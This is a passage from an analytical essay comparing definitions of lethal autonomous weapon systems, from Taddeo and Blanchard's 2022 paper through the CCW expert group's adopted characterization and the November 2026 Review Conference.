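Tsagas (2025), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accepts the definition as value-neutral and uses it as a starting point, but considers it too narrow. He objects to the terms "deployed" and "kinetic force" because they exclude targeting software, such as Project Maven and two programs that Israel reportedly used in choosing bombing targets, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Such software can help determine who dies, though the bomb itself may be unguided and dropped from a crewed aircraft.

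Tsagas's version replaces "deployed" with "employed". It covers any agent that identifies, selects, targets "and/or" attacks a target by itself in a military, security or defence context. He keeps "attack" in the list for cases such as a self-driving supply vehicle that can defend itself but was not designed as an offensive weapon. He makes kinetic force a feature of LAWS alone, and adds material damage as an alternative to it to cover lasers and sonic weapons. He also allows the target of a LAWS to be an object.

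He is right about lasers, because an autonomous laser that burned through a drone would raise the same questions as an autonomous gun, and "physical harm" would cover both. The rest of his rewording has greater drawbacks. Under it, a border camera that picked out a wanted person's face would apparently be an autonomous weapons system, and a weapon that only ever destroyed unoccupied radars would be "lethal".

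Tsagas anticipates the objection that his definition is too broad to be workable. He answers that a definition only starts the regulatory discussion, and that states would still have to decide which uses are a problem. This is reasonable, but the same answer could defend almost any broad definition. States could adopt a narrower definition and still regulate targeting software under separate rules. The choice depends on whether they worry more about machines that use force or machines that recommend it, so the technology alone does not determine whether the definition should be limited to kinetic force.

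Tsagas's change to LAWS at least settles the case of the crewed tank, which Taddeo and Blanchard leave unclear by defining lethal systems by their goal. In other work from 2022, they reasonably distinguish lethal from non-lethal AWS by purpose, because the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and a weapon may kill when nobody meant it to. This explains why an accidental death does not make a weapon lethal, but it does not settle the case of the tank, whose crew will very probably die if the attack works. The simplest fix would be to count an attack on an object as lethal when the attacker expects people to be inside.

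### Whether a definition can be neutral

Taddeo and Blanchard offer the definition in response to the UN institute's warning that each side would define AWS to suit itself. They say that its only purpose is to identify AWS and distinguish them from other weapons, that no policy or strategic aim influenced it, and that it contains nothing normative.

The wording largely lives up to this. It contains nothing like China's "indiscriminate effect", which builds a reason for a ban into the description, and nothing that implies the weapons are acceptable. Britain's Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, but the paper criticises the British definition at such length that any favour to Britain is hard to detect.

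Taddeo and Blanchard may well be right to want a definition that covers existing weapons, but that is a judgement about what states ought to discuss, and Russia would reject it. Any definition helps somebody, because it determines which weapons come under scrutiny. It can still be neutral in a weaker sense if supporters and opponents of a ban can both use it to state their positions. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is mostly neutral in this sense, although the two sides would first have to agree on whether it should say "or" or "and".

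### Koniar's case against both kinds of definition

Koniar, a philosopher at the Catholic University in Ružomberok, Slovakia, doubts that any current definition could be a basis for regulation. He divides the definitions into two groups. One group, which includes those of the US, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, defines autonomy by the relation between human and machine. The other, which includes those of the UK, China, and Taddeo and Blanchard, defines it by how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is.

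Koniar grants that definitions based on human involvement are clear and that people without technical training can use them, but he argues that they are too broad to be useful for regulation. They put existing automated weapons, weapons with machine learning and hypothetical machines with near-human abilities into one category. The Phalanx qualifies in one of its four modes, and Koniar also lists Patriot, Iron Dome, Brimstone and the Harpy. Armies are unlikely to give up effective weapons that they have used for years without much controversy. A ban on everything in the category might also remove precision munitions that reduce civilian deaths.

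Definitions based on sophistication can exclude these weapons, but their supporters disagree about what counts as sophisticated. Some require learning, others independent analysis of information, and others the freedom to choose a target that no human has chosen. Nobody has a test for whether a machine "understands" a commander's intent, as the British definition requires. Koniar also cites Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology and has observed that people call a new machine autonomous until they understand how it works, then decide that it is merely automated. Combining the two approaches does not help, in Koniar's view, because the combined definition still has to explain what makes a machine autonomous rather than automated. He recommends describing the weapons further before defining them.

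His criticism of the second group is strong, and the thermostat problem suggests that it also applies to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. But their definition doesn't fit well in that group, because it includes simple rule-based weapons and relies heavily on the absence of intervention. It is closer to the ICRC's definition than to Britain's, and the main objection to it is that it is too broad.

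That objection is less serious than Koniar thinks. The ICRC uses a broad definition without seeking to ban everything it covers, and a treaty could do the same. Navies could then keep the Phalanx even though it would count as an AWS. The objection would hold against a treaty that banned all AWS.

### Later use, and a proposal to sort weapons by risk

Taddeo and Blanchard reissued their study as a book chapter, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A Dutch doctoral thesis includes their definition, worded with "or", in a table of competing definitions, and Tsagas built his own definition on it. Blanchard and colleagues make the most developed use of the 2022 definition in their risk-based proposal, where they start from it and then assess how dangerous a particular weapon would be in a particular setting.

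They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. It breaks risk into four components:

- *Hazard* is the source of possible harm. It depends on the weapon's autonomy, its ability to adapt, its payload, its range and how long it operates.
- *Exposure* is who and what the weapon could reach, such as civilians, nearby troops, power plants or groundwater.
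- *Vulnerability* is how badly they would suffer. People who cannot leave a combat zone are more vulnerable, for example.
- *Response* is whatever reduces the risk, such as remote deactivation, limits on where the weapon can go, audits and liability rules.

Adaptation matters when assessing hazard, because a weapon that learns is less predictable and therefore more hazardous than one that does not, though it is no more an AWS. The degree of autonomy also affects the hazard, so this assessment can account for the continuum of autonomy that fits awkwardly with a yes-or-no definition.

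Blanchard and colleagues then combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood to rate the risk as negligible, low, high or extreme. They also adjust for the quality of the evidence, so a low estimate of the chance of hitting the wrong target might deserve the same rating as a higher estimate for another failure if the evidence for the low estimate is weak. They present the grid of ratings as a preliminary illustration, and it would need much more work. It rates "serious" harm as a negligible risk when the likelihood is below 20 per cent, which few people would accept for a weapon operating near civilians.

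The last step is to weigh the danger against the benefit, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

The variable I stands for how severely the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. C is the importance of the competing interest, such as national security, in the case at hand. Wx and Wy are the general weights that the community gives to the principle and the interest. A higher result means less tolerance for the weapon. If I is 4, C is 2 and the general weights are equal, the result is 2, which favours the principle.

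Blanchard and colleagues decline to quantify the principles of international humanitarian law, because states have not agreed on the risks and any figures could look arbitrary. They want a forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to set the thresholds, but admit it is hard to say who would belong to the "global community" whose tolerance for risk should count.

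## Official definitions after the paper, 2022 to November 2026

The newest definitions Taddeo and Blanchard compared date from 2020, and governments kept changing their positions after that. The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. Sari cites its definition of an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. This partly answers Roff's worry that a programmer might count as the operator, since someone who supplies training data does not ordinarily operate the weapon. The directive keeps the semi-autonomous category, which includes some "fire and forget" missiles whose targets a human has identified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The 2026 *Defense Primer* adds that US policy does not prohibit developing or using LAWS, contrary to several news reports.

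In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and in 2024 the UK declined to adopt an official definition at all. France and Germany moved towards banning some systems and regulating others. Both joined a Brazilian statement of August 2026, on behalf of 39 states, that endorsed this two-tier approach. France has come a long way since 2016, when it reserved the term for weapons under no human supervision. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the same meeting, its ambassador now wanted a description that was broad and technologically neutral, and that left prohibitions and restrictions to later paragraphs. (The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition, so the wording may be slightly off.)

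The ICRC still defines AWS by what they do, but its October 2025 position paper describes this in more detail. After a human activates the weapon, it applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a generalized "target profile", such as a vehicle's shape or radar signature. The technology can be rudimentary and need not involve AI. The definition therefore covers mines and some loitering munitions, whereas Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines. The ICRC's definition excludes software that only advises people, including the targeting programs that Tsagas wanted to cover. The ICRC treats learning as a legal problem, not a defining feature. If a weapon's functioning can change after activation in ways its user cannot predict, the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature and so already unlawful.

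### The GGE's drafts

In 2023 the CCW's member states asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft called the rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, and paragraph 25 characterizes a LAWS.

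The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the November 2024 version of the GGE on LAWS's rolling text and finds it similar to the US definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) cited here is the version of 18 December 2025. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the adopted sentence. The table shows how the main sentence changed.

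| Version | Link between weapons and components | Ability | Functions | Absent human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | components "enable the system to" | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "human user" | Not mentioned |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can" | "identify, select, and engage" | "human operator" | Not mentioned |
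| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can" | "identify, select, and engage" | "human operating the system" | Not mentioned |
| September 2026 | components "operating together" | "is capable of" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "human being operating the system" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The December 2025 draft added three clarifications under the main sentence:

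- A weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.
- It still counts if somebody can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy an object or cause an injury.
- The description does not prevent states from changing it later or excluding certain types of system.

Norway told the group in August 2026 that requiring identification as well as selection and engagement had been a big concession, which it had accepted because of the clarification about target parameters. The June draft then added a sentence excluding any weapon if the people conducting the attack had determined its specific target or group of targets. Norway called the result "a marked step back".

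### "Operating together"

Several delegations disliked "functionally integrated", for different reasons. Israel feared it would bring in external components that were not part of the weapon. Russia wanted to ensure the description covered systems whose sensors, command units and weapons are physically separate. The United States wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, not its individual components, identifies and engages the target.

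The chair replaced the phrase with "operate together" on 31 August. The next morning, Germany, Denmark and South Africa welcomed the change as simpler or clearer, and Israel called it a positive step, according to United Nations records. The chair maintained that the new words meant the same thing and only avoided terms that delegations might understand differently.

Sari doubts this. He takes functional integration to mean that a component belongs to the weapon system only if the weapon needs it to operate. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. Components can "operate together" much more loosely. In a network, one sensor may detect a possible target, another may confirm it, and whichever launcher is best placed may fire. The components that make up the autonomous weapon could then differ from one attack to the next,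 and it might not be possible to specify them in advance.

Sari thinks "capable of" widens the description further. Read literally, the description might include a sensor merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to put equipment that is not a weapon through the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. He does not think such a wide scope is necessarily a flaw, but says it is unclear whether anyone intended it.

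The grammar counts somewhat against the widest reading, because the combination must be capable of the attack, and a sensor alone is not. But the grammar does not settle which sensors belong to the combination. If Sari is right, Israel replaced a phrase it found too broad with a broader one.

### Loss of life

On 31 August, five states pushed for the main sentence to mention lethality. Russia proposed "causing death to a person", arguing that a weapon that only damaged infrastructure was outside the group's mandate. The United States, India and Israel asked for "with lethal force", and India was willing to drop the clarification about non-lethal use in return. China wanted the text to say that LAWS are designed to kill people.

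France objected that IHL contains no definition of lethality. Switzerland warned that the additions would create new boundaries to interpret. Norway pointed out that if the test were whether anyone died, nobody could classify a weapon until after it had been fired. It also opposed a test of design intent, because intent is hard to prove and most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that people can use for different purposes.

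The chair put "with lethal force" into a new draft the same day. Greece supported it fully, and Germany could accept it if the clarification about non-lethal use stayed. Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark preferred "with force" or could settle for it. Belgium feared that "lethal" would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. United Nations records show that on 3 September the chair was still thinking about paragraph 25 and asked delegates not to discuss it. The text adopted the next day included the words about loss of life. The demand to mention lethality clearly came from Russia, the United States, India, Israel and China, with support from Greece, but it is unclear who drafted the final phrase. Its focus on an actual death is closest to Russia's proposal.

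The chair's draft of 31 August dropped "can" and described components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. The UK asked him to restore "can". Norway agreed, because without a word for ability the main sentence would undercut the clarification about non-lethal use. The change to "is capable of" restored the reference to ability and made it more explicit than "can" had.

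Before the adoption, the chair put his reading of the paragraph on record, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that "is capable of" governs everything that follows, including the loss of life, so the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose of its design. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. No delegation disputed the chair's reading when he invited comments. The clarification about non-lethal use remained as point (b), so a system that can kill still counts when somebody uses it without killing. Points (a) and (c) also remained, with (a) in its longer, two-sentence June form.

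On this reading, the new words exclude only weapons that cannot kill. They also make clear that an autonomous missile that targets crewed tanks is a LAWS, because it can kill the crew even though its target is an object. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of lethal systems leaves this case unclear.

The wording still expresses this poorly. "Results in loss of life" sounds like it describes what happened, and a government that wanted to exempt its anti-radar or anti-ship weapons could argue that killing is not what they do. Point (b) answers that argument well, but omitting the phrase would have made the answer unnecessary.

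### Which targets a human has chosen

Delegates argued just as hard over point (a). Its first sentence keeps a weapon within the description even if a human determines "a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. The second excludes a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". China wanted to delete the first sentence because it might cover ordinary missiles.

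Pakistan had the opposite concern. Armed forces normally describe groups of targets by their characteristics, so if "all tanks" were a specific group, the second sentence would cancel the first. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" to rule this out, and Brazil, Switzerland, Norway and Austria preferred that word order. The chair kept his own wording but recorded an understanding that gives the ICRC most of what it wanted. Under that understanding, a specific group is one the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is a LAWS.

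Three days earlier, Norway had helpfully explained that enemy vehicles in general are not a specific group, but "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is. The US directive has never explained its similar phrase, "specific target groups", so the chair's statement is an improvement. But because it is only a statement, lawyers who read paragraph 25 without the record of the meeting will find the same ambiguity as before.

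Brazil pointed out that even when a crew has selected the target, a munition may search for it for days while civilians move into the area. Brazil therefore wanted to exclude a weapon from the definition only if the attackers also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair proposed the wording "moment of engagement", while the UK preferred "circumstances" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore objected that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, only anticipate them. China added that forces have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War without knowing exactly when they would go off.

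### The radar-seeking munition again

Under the September text, the radar-seeking munition from the earlier comparison is a LAWS. Its seeker, signal library and warhead operate together. Humans choose only the category of target. The munition then identifies a radar, selects it and dives into it without an operator intervening, and the explosion can kill the radar's crew. It would still be a LAWS if the radar turned out to be unstaffed, because it is capable of killing.

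The second sentence of point (a) would exclude the munition if the crew had already located a particular radar and sent the munition to destroy it. The same would probably be true if they had identified an air-defence battery with three radars and left the munition to strike any of them, since the battery is a particular formation. The exclusion would not cover a target described as "every radar in this valley", because that is a category within an area. The same munition can therefore be a LAWS in one use and not in another, depending on what its crew knows. This follows from describing weapons partly by how people use them, and it is hard to reconcile with the chair's insistence that capability is what matters.

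A drone that relays signals to the munition might also become part of the LAWS while the two operate together. Under the wording "functionally integrated", it would have been easier to argue that the drone only helped the munition without being part of the system.

### How the text compares with the 2022 analysis

Taddeo and Blanchard wanted definitions to separate autonomy from the absence of human control, and the GGE's text makes this separation. Paragraph 25 requires only that no human operating the system intervenes. The text covers control in its rules for using LAWS. In the December 2025 draft, those rules called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They also required that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or that it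 be able to destroy or disable itself.

The characterization also doesn't mention learning. Instead, under the December draft, states were to ensure that a system could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Some version of this rule seems to have survived, because Turkey stated for the record before the adoption that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorized. The rule addresses the concern behind Taddeo and Blanchard's criticism of definitions that omit adaptation, since it places a limit on weapons that learn without narrowing the category to them.

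Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 paper defines a lethal system by its goal of using force against people, whereas the GGE rejected tests based on purpose and settled on a capability to kill. The GGE's text also requires all three functions, while the paper's definition requires only one ("identify, select or attack"). Requiring all three avoids covering every homing missile, but it leaves open the loophole Sari described, in which token human approval keeps a system outside the definition.

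These similarities are not evidence that the paper influenced the talks. Neither the December 2025 draft nor the ICRC's submission of August 2026 cites Taddeo and Blanchard, and no delegate mentioned them in the debate on paragraph 25 on the morning of 31 August. No other citation by a delegation or in a GGE document is known. The US directive, which already defined autonomy by the absence of intervention, is a more likely common source.

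### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the September session, the ICRC urged states to keep paragraph 25 as it was. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the June characterization "workable and principled" and said that states must not weaken it or reduce its scope. The ICRC also wanted two rules that the draft lacked: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a limit on targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A warship is unlikely to switch to civilian use, but a bus that has carried soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. The September text met the ICRC's demand about scope only if one accepts the chair's account of "loss of life".

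According to United Nations records, Austria said the following week that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. It still wanted the report to become the basis for negotiations, as did many other states. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the supporters as of 4 September, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text incomplete but sufficient. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

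The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Stop Killer Robots' own tally midway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was equal to about three quarters of the number of parties to the CCW, though some of the 98 may not be parties. The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, lists Israel as an opponent of a binding treaty alongside Russia and the United States.

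When the conference ended on the morning of 21 November, states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will continue drafting until 2028. It will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Point (c) of paragraph 25 allows states to modify the characterization during that work, so they may reopen the disputes over networks, lethality and groups of targets.
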